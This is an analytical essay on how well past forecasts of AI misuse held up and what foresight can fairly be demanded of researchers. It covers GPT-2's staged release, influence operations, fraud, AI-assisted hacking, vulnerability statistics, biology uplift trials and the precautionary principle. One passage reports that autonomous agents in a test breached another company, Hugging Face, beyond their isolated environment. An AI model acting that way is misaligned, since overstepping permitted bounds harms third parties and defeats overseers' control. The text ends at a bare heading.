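In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's main fears were that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts on social media, according to its report on the decision, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI also thought GPT-2 could make disinformation campaigns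 cheaper, though it was unsure how to describe that risk.

OpenAI released the model in stages while it watched for misuse. A version with 124 million parameters came out in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so the company could use what it learned from each one to decide about the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI.

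OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. People there did discuss misusing GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues attributed this to press coverage of the announcement, and the discussion had declined by May. The participants seemed to understand little about machine learning. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It admitted it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

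Some of the research gave reasons for caution. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better samples. It also estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but by November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

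OpenAI released the full model anyway. Readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Withholding it was also becoming pointless. By August, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large. A student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy changed his mind after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

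Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative initial reaction among academic language researchers, who said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Six months later, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), opinion was still divided over whether withholding the model was a smart precaution or a stunt.

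The fear of misuse was exaggerated as a forecast about GPT-2 itself. The model was too unreliable to write convincing messages without a lot of supervision, which Solaiman and colleagues recognised by November. But the critics who called it nothing special were wrong about where the technology was going. Solaiman and colleagues also made a better but less noticed prediction that somebody would eventually offer the public an easy way to generate text at scale, which unskilled people could then misuse. They said the date was hard to predict. OpenAI opened such a service the following year.

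OpenAI's decision to delay the full model is easier to defend than its forecast of misuse. The model was only modestly useful and the delay lasted nine months. OpenAI used the time to test how readers responded to the model's text, how well detectors could identify it, and what the model produced when fine-tuned on extremist material, which few developers had done before. The delay probably prevented little harm, since no wave of misuse is known to have followed the full release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later. It also describes how the method can fail, as when Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022 and somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

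### Propaganda, recruitment and fraud

In 2018, Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They expected automated propaganda targeted at individuals, convincing imitations of real voices and faces, and fraudulent emails automatically tailored to each victim. In 2021, Bender and colleagues added extremist recruitment through message boards full of machine-generated posts.

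In January 2023, Josh Goldstein and colleagues published a more detailed forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. An influence operation is a covert campaign to change what people believe. Goldstein's group expected language models to attract more propagandists and to make firms that sell propaganda more important. Campaigns would become larger and might use chatbots to argue with people individually. The text would be more persuasive, and it would be harder to detect because propagandists would no longer need to paste the same message everywhere.

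In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran. A commercial firm in Israel ran the fifth, and Goldstein and colleagues had correctly forecast that propagandists for hire would use language models. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate them and fix code. But none of the five operations got past the second step on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads.

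Weak writing was probably not what held these campaigns back. In a 2024 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with a typical propaganda claim, compared with 47% of those who had read real foreign propaganda and 44% of those who had read articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The model was therefore nearly as persuasive as the professionals, at least among people paid to read the articles. A real propagandist also has to get people to read the article, and a language model did little to help with that.

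Evidence from the 2024 elections suggests the same conclusion. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 known uses of AI in elections that year and found no intention to deceive in half of them. They judged that the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. But most of the 78 cases involved pictures, video or sound, so they are weaker evidence about text.

Personal targeting, which Brundage and colleagues had stressed, may matter less than people feared. In a 2025 study with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade made much more difference than tailoring its arguments to each person. The more persuasive models also tended to produce more false claims. Such models could do more damage in a long conversation than in a fake article, and far more people talk to chatbots now than in 2024, so the failures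 of the 2024 campaigns are poor evidence about how future ones will do.

There is much less evidence on extremist recruitment. The Middlebury researchers showed that fine-tuned models could produce extremist propaganda, and Boko Haram reportedly uses AI in its operations, but neither shows that anyone has filled a message board as Bender and colleagues described. It may have happened unnoticed.

Forecasts of fraud have been more accurate. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested fraudulent emails on 101 volunteers in 2024. When a language model looked up recipients online and wrote each a tailored message, 54% clicked the link. Emails written by human experts also got 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary fraudulent emails. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a chat service with over 10,000 monthly users was offering Anthropic's model Claude to romance swindlers to write emotionally intelligent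 messages. Swindlers are now documented users of language models, though nobody has a good estimate of how much money they steal because of these models.

### Software flaws and attacks

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to automate the discovery of software flaws and parts of the work of hacking. OpenAI's original fears about GPT-2 concerned only text. Solaiman and colleagues mention programming, but they list code completion among the model's beneficial uses, which was reasonable in 2019. Seven years later, general-purpose models can use the same skill to write working attacks.

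The five-year horizon set by Brundage and colleagues ended early in 2023, before attackers are known to have handed much of their work to a model. The clearest cases came in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 targets. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords it reported finding did not work. Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted the kind of attack but expected it about two and a half years too early. They were also right that AI would help both skilled and less skilled attackers.

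The number of recorded security flaws has grown much faster than the number of known attacks. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted over 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 1,363 of about 100,200 flaws, or roughly 1.4%.

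This share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck calls the share stable, but it has been stable only recently. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so some recent flaws will be exploited later.

When the total number of flaws grows, the number exploited also grows, even if the exploited share is stable. Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If VulnCheck counted the same way in November, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the next four and a half months, which raises the monthly rate from about 80 to about 190. Other counts show smaller increases. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year,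 while recorded flaws rose 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*.

AI's part in the increase is hard to establish. The Google researchers whom Greig quotes say that AI is "measurably changing" the pace at which people find and exploit flaws, but say only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI useful for turning published repairs and reports into attacks. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, rather than to a flood of attacks on previously unknown ones. In one case, an AI research agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software as part of protective work. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined within a week, though they may not have needed AI to do so.

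Evidence that attackers are getting faster is mixed too. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers exploited only about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, almost as many as in earlier years. Flaws found with AI's help were no more dangerous than others, since attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that the risk is real but has so far been exaggerated. He was writing about a period when few people could use the strongest models.

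Forecasts of the number of software flaws are unusual because anyone can check the numbers. In 2025, the final total of 49,972 fell just within the range forecast by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which had an upper end of 50,000, according to Computer Weekly. In 2026, the number of flaws ran 46% above FIRST's original forecast, and by July FIRST expected about 66,000 for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency had already counted more than 67,000 by late September. Experts then projected 96,000 for the year, and VulnCheck's count passed that figure in November.

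FIRST's forecasters had mentioned 100,000 as a plausible total for 2026, but their central estimate extended a trend from years when people did most of the searching. A research group can make the same mistake if it bases p₀, the chance of misuse without its release, on last year's attacks.

### Biology

In July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks by supplying knowledge they lack. He presented this as a substantial risk. The forecast is easier to test than most because it specifies a timeframe and a mechanism. The two-year mark passed in July 2025, while the largest public laboratory trial was under way.

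Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of the day as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual misuse classifiers. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless substitute and did not tell anyone how to do the tasks.

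Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, though chance could explain the difference. People with models also got further through most of the individual steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that models helped.

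The trial does not rule out a meaningful effect, because so few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to a rise of about 160%. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. An attacker might also keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

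An earlier trial looked more alarming but was very small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024, and five used only the internet. Three people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four.

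The results after a second attempt are unclear. Four of the five people with the model had succeeded by then. In the other group, Romero-Severson and colleagues say that one more person succeeded, which would bring the total to two, but they report three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial does not show what either group could have done alone. The researchers call it a pilot study and ask for larger ones.

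Results on computer-based tasks are very different. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four tests for which expert results were available, and the models often did even better alone. Knowledge is evidently easier to get from a model than skill with equipment, so a forecast based only on written tests will tend to exaggerate what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

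Evidence on whether language models help people plan attacks is mixed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model, and experts marked the plans. The researchers confirmed that models materially improved the plans only for radiological attacks. They also describe an earlier trial by RAND, an American research institute, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. The teams with models from the summer of 2023 did not do significantly better than those without.

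Laboratory work therefore gave Amodei's forecast little support at the two-year mark. The three-year mark passed in July 2026, and neither trial tested a model from that year. Models have improved so much since mid-2025 that the result of Hong and colleagues is better treated as a baseline than as reassurance about current models.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Kind of harm | Timing | Size | Actor |
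|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Right about fraud, propaganda and hacking | Too early for largely automated hacking | No figure to check | Right about both states and less skilled criminals |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Right for later models | Too early | Too high for GPT-2 | Right to worry about states, which it could not monitor |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021, on recruitment | Feasible, but hardly documented | No date to check | No figure to check | Unconfirmed |
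| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 | Right | Confirmed within 16 months | Known campaigns reached few people | Right about states and firms for hire |
| Amodei, 2023, on biology | Unconfirmed | Not borne out after two years, untested after three | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| FIRST, July 2026, on the number of flaws | Right | Right | Too low by at least a third | Not part of the forecast |

The first column makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Brundage and colleagues listed many dangers, and a long enough list will contain some that come true. They also expected attacks with drones and self-driving cars, which have little to do with language models. A fairer score would count the misses as well, but a predicted danger can't be counted as a miss if the forecast gave no date for it.

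Forecasts have been weakest on the scale of misuse, which matters most for dividing a budget. A group that knows only that fraud is possible cannot tell whether to spend ten hours or a thousand on mitigating it.

### What the early lists missed

In August 2025, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, earning money for a government under sanctions. Some of them could apparently neither program well nor write professional English without it. The early forecasts concentrated on single deceptive messages, but these workers used a model to keep up a deception for months. Much of what it produced was ordinary, competent work, so a filter for harmful requests would block very little.

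Cornelißen writes that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, have received so many reports of flaws, many from researchers with AI tools, that since October they have accepted reports of minor flaws only in public. Forecasters had worried that attackers would find flaws faster than defenders could, but most of the people who overwhelmed curl's maintainers were trying to help. The growing backlog of unfixed flaws still benefits attackers.

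In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had breached another company, Hugging Face, during a test, though no person had intended it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside an isolated environment. The attack took hours, whereas a person would probably have needed weeks. Forecasters of misuse can't be blamed for omitting an accident, but a plan that covers only deliberate attacks would have missed this one, and the lack of intent did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

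### When a warning works

If a forecast leads people to take precautions that prevent the harm, it can look like a false alarm and count against the forecaster, even though the warning was useful.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, warning that the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. By the end of June, attackers had exploited only one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to the programme. He takes this as a sign that the warning was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the restriction worked, or that maintainers repaired the flaws in time.

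Events after a precaution ends can help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI lifted its restriction on GPT-2 in November 2019 and no known wave of misuse followed, so the delay probably had not prevented one. The restriction on Mythos Preview became much less effective in November 2026, when anyone could download a model that did about as well as a later Mythos model on some of the British institute's tests. If the warning was right, attacks on previously unknown flaws should increase over the following months, unless defenders use the same models to fix the flaws first.

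Forecasters can make their predictions easier to assess by stating the conditions they depend on. "Criminals will use open-weight models to attack hospitals by 2028 if developers do not filter their training data" is testable whether or not developers filter their data, though if they do, the result is little evidence of what would have happened otherwise. If a forecast leaves out the condition, people may argue about it afterwards.

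### Misuse that nobody sees

In October 2019, while OpenAI was watching forums for misuse of GPT-2, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used the model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of all the comments the proposal received. Officials learned that a model had written them because Weiss, who was running an experiment, told the officials and withdrew the comments. A lobbyist who did the same thing would have had a strong reason not to disclose it.

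The known cases of misuse are a biased sample. Developers see only what happens on their own servers, nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer, and careless operators are easier to catch than careful ones. Campaigns that deceive their readers will often also go unnoticed by the people who count campaigns. This bias may partly explain the low reach of the five operations that OpenAI stopped in 2024, although a campaign that persuades millions of people is hard to hide completely.

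Security researchers can at least estimate how much one list misses by comparing it with another source. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as decoys and records who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws, and only 12 of those flaws were on the US government's list. That list has its own rules for what to include, so the other 49 are not all oversights, but anyone who measured misuse by the list alone would have missed them.

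Nothing similar exists for propaganda or fraud. Even when investigators find a fraudulent letter, they usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, and the victim has no reason to ask. Large physical attacks are easier to count, which is an advantage of the nine predictions by Casper and colleagues. But investigators might never learn what part AI played in an attack.

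## How much foresight can be demanded of researchers?

Even specialists have often misjudged when misuse would happen and how much damage it would do, so it would be unfair to expect better predictions from a linguist with one afternoon to consider how criminals might use her work. But the specialists' mistakes don't excuse a researcher who never looked for possible misuse. How much foresight others can fairly demand of her depends mostly on what she could have found out and how much harm was at stake.

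### Early ignorance and late control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet tell what it will do to society. By the time they can tell, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

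It took decades for society to lose control over cars, as towns grew up around them. A research group that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model in an afternoon, on a day it chooses. Between the end of training and that day, the group can test the finished model while keeping it private, so the Collingridge dilemma is much less severe during that period. The group with the software-repair model could not have known in its first month how good the model would be, but by the tenth month it knew, and the weights were still on its own server. It still could not test how gangs and maintainers would behave once they had the model.

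Collingridge recommended that people keep trying to control technology, through decisions they can correct later. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that AI is so hard to govern that precautions have to start early in the research. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023), in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, draw on their work on dual use in the Human Brain Project, a European programme with about 500 researchers. They favour continued discussion between scientists and others, because nobody can know in advance all the issues a new technology will raise. The dilemma is therefore a poor argument against forecasting early, even though it shows the risk of relying on a single forecast.

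### Harms that nobody listed

With a new technology, we may not know which outcomes are possible, which is harder to deal with than not knowing how likely each one is. If a bag contains red and black marbles in unknown proportions, we at least know which colours might come out. The psychologist Michael Smithson, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, shows how difficult it is to assign probabilities when the possible outcomes are unknown.

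His example is a race between three greyhounds. Someone who knows nothing about the dogs would give each a one-in-three chance of winning. If ties are possible, there are seven outcomes, and she would give each dog a one-in-seven chance of winning outright. Her estimate changes only because the list of outcomes has changed. Likewise, a research group that divides the future into "fraud" and "no fraud" may estimate a different probability of fraud from one that lists six kinds of fraud.

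People also underestimate whatever the list leaves out. Smithson cites a 1978 study in which people estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car might not start. They gave a cause a higher probability when the list named it than when it was grouped with all other causes. Misuse checklists can create the same problem, because a group that answers no to every question will tend to underrate dangers that aren't on the checklist.

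Smithson suggests using the bias to produce low and high estimates of the risk. One group of experts estimates the chance of any harmful consequence. A second group estimates the chance of each consequence on a list, which includes a category for everything else. The first group's estimate will probably be lower than the sum of the second group's, and the two figures make a fairly defensible range.

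Giving a range is also more honest than giving a single figure, though people are bad at producing ranges. When researchers ask people for a range with a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the range typically contains it less than half the time. People do better when somebody else supplies the range and they judge how likely it is to contain the answer. Smithson thinks a society that values discovery will have to tolerate some unknowns whatever method it uses.

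### Steady scores and sudden skills

Developers can predict some things about future models fairly well. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. This score was above the trend, but five points is only about four months' progress at the earlier rate.

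An overall score doesn't show which skills a model will have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect this improvement.

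Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time will get about 11% of answers right (0.8¹⁰). If it improves to 95% on each part, it will get about 60% right (0.95¹⁰). An improvement of less than a fifth on each part therefore raises the score more than fivefold.

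An attacker needs every part of an attack to work, so the danger can jump even when a model improves gradually at each part. Developers can see such a jump coming by measuring the parts separately. A developer that counts only completed attacks will get little warning of a jump like the one in working Firefox exploits between two of Anthropic's models.

It is reasonable to expect a developer to assume that a generally better model may acquire dangerous skills, and to test for them at regular intervals, including skills the developer never tried to teach. Expecting the developer to predict months in advance which dangerous skill will emerge would be unreasonable.

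### When ignorance is an excuse

John Forge argues that whether ignorance excuses someone depends on whether she was in a position to know. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, he imagines a railway guard who doesn't realise that a disabled passenger needs extra time to board, and signals the driver to leave. Another traveller on the platform who made the same mistake would not be to blame, because checking was the guard's job. Forge argues that scientists have a similar responsibility for their own research.

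Vanderheiden (2016) describes an obligation to close the gap between what people know and what others can reasonably expect them to know. On the standard view, he writes, this obligation is limited by what information is available and how difficult or expensive it is to get.

This standard excuses some of researchers' ignorance about attackers. David Resnik, also writing in the collection, points out that scientists often lack the expertise to make decisions about dual use, and that members of university biosafety committees may have no access to information about national security threats. A computational linguist can't know that an intelligence agency has seen a gang looking for the kind of tool she is building. But much about ordinary fraud is public, and she can find out what her own model does, so she has far less excuse for not knowing its abilities than for not knowing the gang's plans.

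Some ignorance is the researcher's own fault. Suppose a group never tests its model, and a swindler then uses the model for fraud, relying on a capability that an hour of testing would have revealed. Smith (1983) distinguishes three traditional views of such cases. On the conservative view, the ignorance is no excuse, so the group is to blame for its part in the fraud as well as for failing to test. On the moderate view, the ignorance partly excuses the group's part in the fraud. On the liberal view, it fully excuses that part, and the group is to blame only for failing to test. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, but a research group doesn't have to settle the matter before it acts, because failing to test is a fault on all three.

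A group can also be ignorant because someone who knew better kept quiet. *Moral responsibility, culpable ignorance and suppressed disagreement* observes that people usually take silence for agreement, but a silenced colleague may have information that would have prevented the harm. If students are afraid to contradict the head of their laboratory, he may sincerely believe that nobody saw a problem. Looking for misuse therefore includes asking the most junior members of the group and making it safe for them to answer.

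### Judging after the harm

People who judge a researcher after a disaster know that it happened, which she did not know when she made her decisions. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect of such knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked some participants whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of this second group, 57% found the city negligent, although both groups had the same evidence about the risk.

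Hindsight bias makes a strict standard of foresight more dangerous than it seems. After a newspaper has explained how a model was misused, it is easy to believe that the researchers should have foreseen it, and this is true of almost any misuse. A dated record of what the group considered, written before the release, helps. Investigators could also give the record to a few experts without telling them what happened, and ask whether they would have released the model.

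### Predicting the benefits

A weakness of the modest view is that researchers make predictions about their work all the time. The philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientists by arguing that both their findings and the uses of those findings are unpredictable. According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir, Forge replies that experiments rely on the predictable behaviour of things such as atoms and viruses, and that patent applicants have to foresee how people will use an invention. He accepts that uses are unpredictable when several lines of research come together in a genuine innovation. He concludes that scientists can see where their research will lead "sometimes but not always".

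Grant proposals are even better evidence for the stronger view. Applicants routinely list the benefits they expect, and Forge, in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, sees no reason why they couldn't list undesirable outcomes as well. The two kinds of prediction differ, because applicants intend to bring about the benefits themselves, whereas misuse depends on strangers. Many of the promised benefits are also little more than hopes, so listing them doesn't show that applicants can predict anything. But a funder can at least ask applicants to put the same effort into describing misuse. If a team can write two pages on how hospitals will use its model, it can also write half a page on how a criminal might use it.

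Researchers also know their models better than outsiders do. They can foresee a kind of misuse without foreseeing any particular case. Physicists in 1939 and 1940 could see that their measurements of uranium might help Nazi Germany build a bomb, without having to predict Hiroshima. Forge says Frédéric Joliot-Curie acted irresponsibly by publishing nuclear data after his fellow physicist Leo Szilard had urged him not to.

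### A model that writes persuasive text

The distinction between a kind of misuse and a particular case could justify almost any demand if the kind is broad enough, though the distinction sounds convincing. Suppose a public health team trains a model to persuade people to go for cancer screening. The model discusses each person's doubts patiently and is good at overcoming them. The team wants to publish the weights so that clinics in other countries can adapt the model.

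The team can foresee that somebody will use the model to deceive people. This is almost certainly true, but it is also true of the telephone, and it is too general for the team to act on. At the other extreme, nobody could foresee that a man in Leeds will use the model next March to take £9,000 from a particular widow, though knowing this would be very useful.

A useful prediction lies between these two. The team can foresee that swindlers will use the model to keep up hundreds of friendly conversations at once with people whose money they want. It can work this out without knowing any swindlers, because the model is good at overcoming doubts, one person can run many copies of it, and romance fraud is a well-known crime. To guard against this, the team could keep the weights private, limit how many conversations each clinic can run, and train the model to end any conversation that turns to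 payments.

So the distinction survives, as long as the kind of misuse is defined narrowly enough to affect a decision. Courts also have to decide how narrowly to define a danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of hot liquid at a factory, and a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, although a splash would have been foreseeable. Burns were foreseeable in both cases, but the results differ because the judges in *Hughes* defined the danger more broadly.

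Even a well-chosen description of a harm does not specify how much of it will occur. A research team might expect ten fraud victims when there turn out to be ten thousand, or fear a wave of propaganda that never finds an audience, as happened with the influence operations of 2024. The team would deserve blame for taking no precautions against fraud, but it would be much harder to blame it for misjudging the number of victims.

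### The precautionary principle

Many people respond to such uncertainty with the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers developed from the late 1960s. Kuhlau, Höglund and colleagues (2011), in *A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, proposed a version for dual use. It requires the scientific community to take precautions that address any "serious and credible concern" that legitimate research threatens human health and security.

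The philosopher Steve Clarke, in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, objects that people use the name "precautionary principle" for very different rules. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. A 1994 European conference on the seas went furthest, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop the activity.

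The strictest rule tends to forbid everything. Clarke imagines a country running short of energy. Nuclear power might cause an accident, fossil fuels make climate change worse, and persuading people to use less energy might lead to social unrest. Someone who followed the rule consistently could choose none of these. The repair group would be in the same position, because publishing its model could help attackers and withholding it could leave flaws unrepaired.

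People seldom notice the contradiction because they apply the rule to one option at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that this caused 350 extra road deaths by the end of the year, more than the 266 people who died on the four planes. He thinks the phrase "dual-use dilemma" encourages the same mistake because it suggests there are only two options.

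Defenders of the principle reply that it should apply only to risks above some level of seriousness. Clarke calls this a "Goldilocks strategy". If the level is too high, the principle excludes many of the risks people worry about, and if it is too low, the contradictions return. When outcomes are uncertain, nobody can be sure what the right level is.

A better reply is to replace the single level of precaution with precautions that increase with the severity of the harm and the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon justifies a month of testing, which takes little effort and leaves every option open, but it doesn't justify abandoning the project. Kuhlau and colleagues seem to have a similar view, since they conclude that the precautionary principle is useful as a flexible moral principle that depends on context.

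Smithson's work shows why the intermediate measures matter so much. Put the best outcome, in which a group releases its model and nobody tries to misuse it, at 1. Put the worst, in which the group releases it and somebody does, at 0. Withholding the model is worth some value v in either case. If p is the chance that somebody tries to misuse it, releasing is worth 1 − p, so the group should release when

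p < 1 − v

Neither a strict nor a lenient limit on p is attractive. If the group insists that p must be below 1% before it releases anything, it is committed to a v of at least 0.99, which means that giving up the model's benefits hardly matters compared with the worst outcome. Someone who thinks that withholding is a real loss, and puts v at 0.7, should release even when the chance of misuse is 29%.

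Adding a third option solves the problem. The figures here are invented.

| | Nobody tries to misuse it | Somebody tries |
|---|---|---|
| Free release | 1 | 0 |
| Restricted access | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| No release | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The group should now release the model freely only if the chance of attempted misuse is below about 9%, restrict access if the chance is between 9% and 56%, and withhold the model if the chance is higher. The group can be cautious about free release without treating the research as worthless. It also needs much less foresight, because it only has to know which of three broad ranges the probability falls in.

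Clarke could fairly answer that this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis and that the precautionary principle has disappeared. That is mostly true, and all that remains of the principle is a reminder that unproven risks still count. Clarke asks whether scientists need reminding. Some apparently do, since some respondents to Kaffee and colleagues' survey took no precautions.

### Students, laboratories, companies and funders

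If the duty is limited by the information researchers have and the time and money it takes to get more, the standard can't be the same for everyone. A master's student who fine-tunes a small public model for a dissertation has a few months and no budget, and her supervisor chose the topic. It is fair to expect her to spend an hour considering how people might misuse the result and to raise any concerns. If she tells her supervisor and he dismisses them, he bears most of the responsibility for what follows.

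A university laboratory can do more because it has experienced staff, usually decides what to release, and can find a security specialist elsewhere on campus or pay one for a day's work. It should write its misuse scenarios before the project starts and test the finished model against them before release. It can't be expected to run trials with hundreds of participants, or to know about threats that governments keep secret.

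The standard for a company that trains frontier models should be far higher. Its models have abilities that nobody has had to deal with before, so it can't rely on other people's experience. It can afford to hire people who understand fraud, biology and hacking, and to test what an attacker could do with the model after further training. It also sees how customers misuse its earlier models, information that universities lack. If it finds a new kind of fraud on its servers in May, it can't call the same fraud unforeseeable when it releases a better model in October.

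The duty to foresee how projects combine belongs mainly to funders, who know less than researchers about any one model but see many projects at once. A funder may notice that four of its groups are each building a harmless part of something dangerous, which none of the groups could have known. A government funder can also ask officials with access to classified information whether a proposal worries them, and the officials need not tell the researchers why.

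### Looking with care, and looking again

Researchers have no duty to predict misuse correctly. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of a certain misuse at 5%, takes sensible precautions and releases its model, and the misuse happens. The estimate may still have been correct, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Punishing researchers for wrong predictions would mostly punish them for bad luck. It would also discourage them from writing predictions down, making it harder to learn from mistakes.

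A duty merely to look for risks is easy to fake, since authors who spent less than an hour on an impact statement had, in a sense, looked. An assessor can instead ask whether the search could have revealed a risk. A laboratory that tested its model for a skill it hoped not to find, and consulted someone with no stake in the release, has made a real effort even if it found nothing. Asking only its own members whether they were worried would not be enough.

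The duty also lasts longer than the project. Researchers who learn of a new kind of misuse after publishing a model's weights can still warn the likely victims, help with defences and hold back the next version. This is a lot to ask of a student who has graduated and left research. Her department could keep the record and review it once a year, at least for models that many people still download.

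### What the law asks

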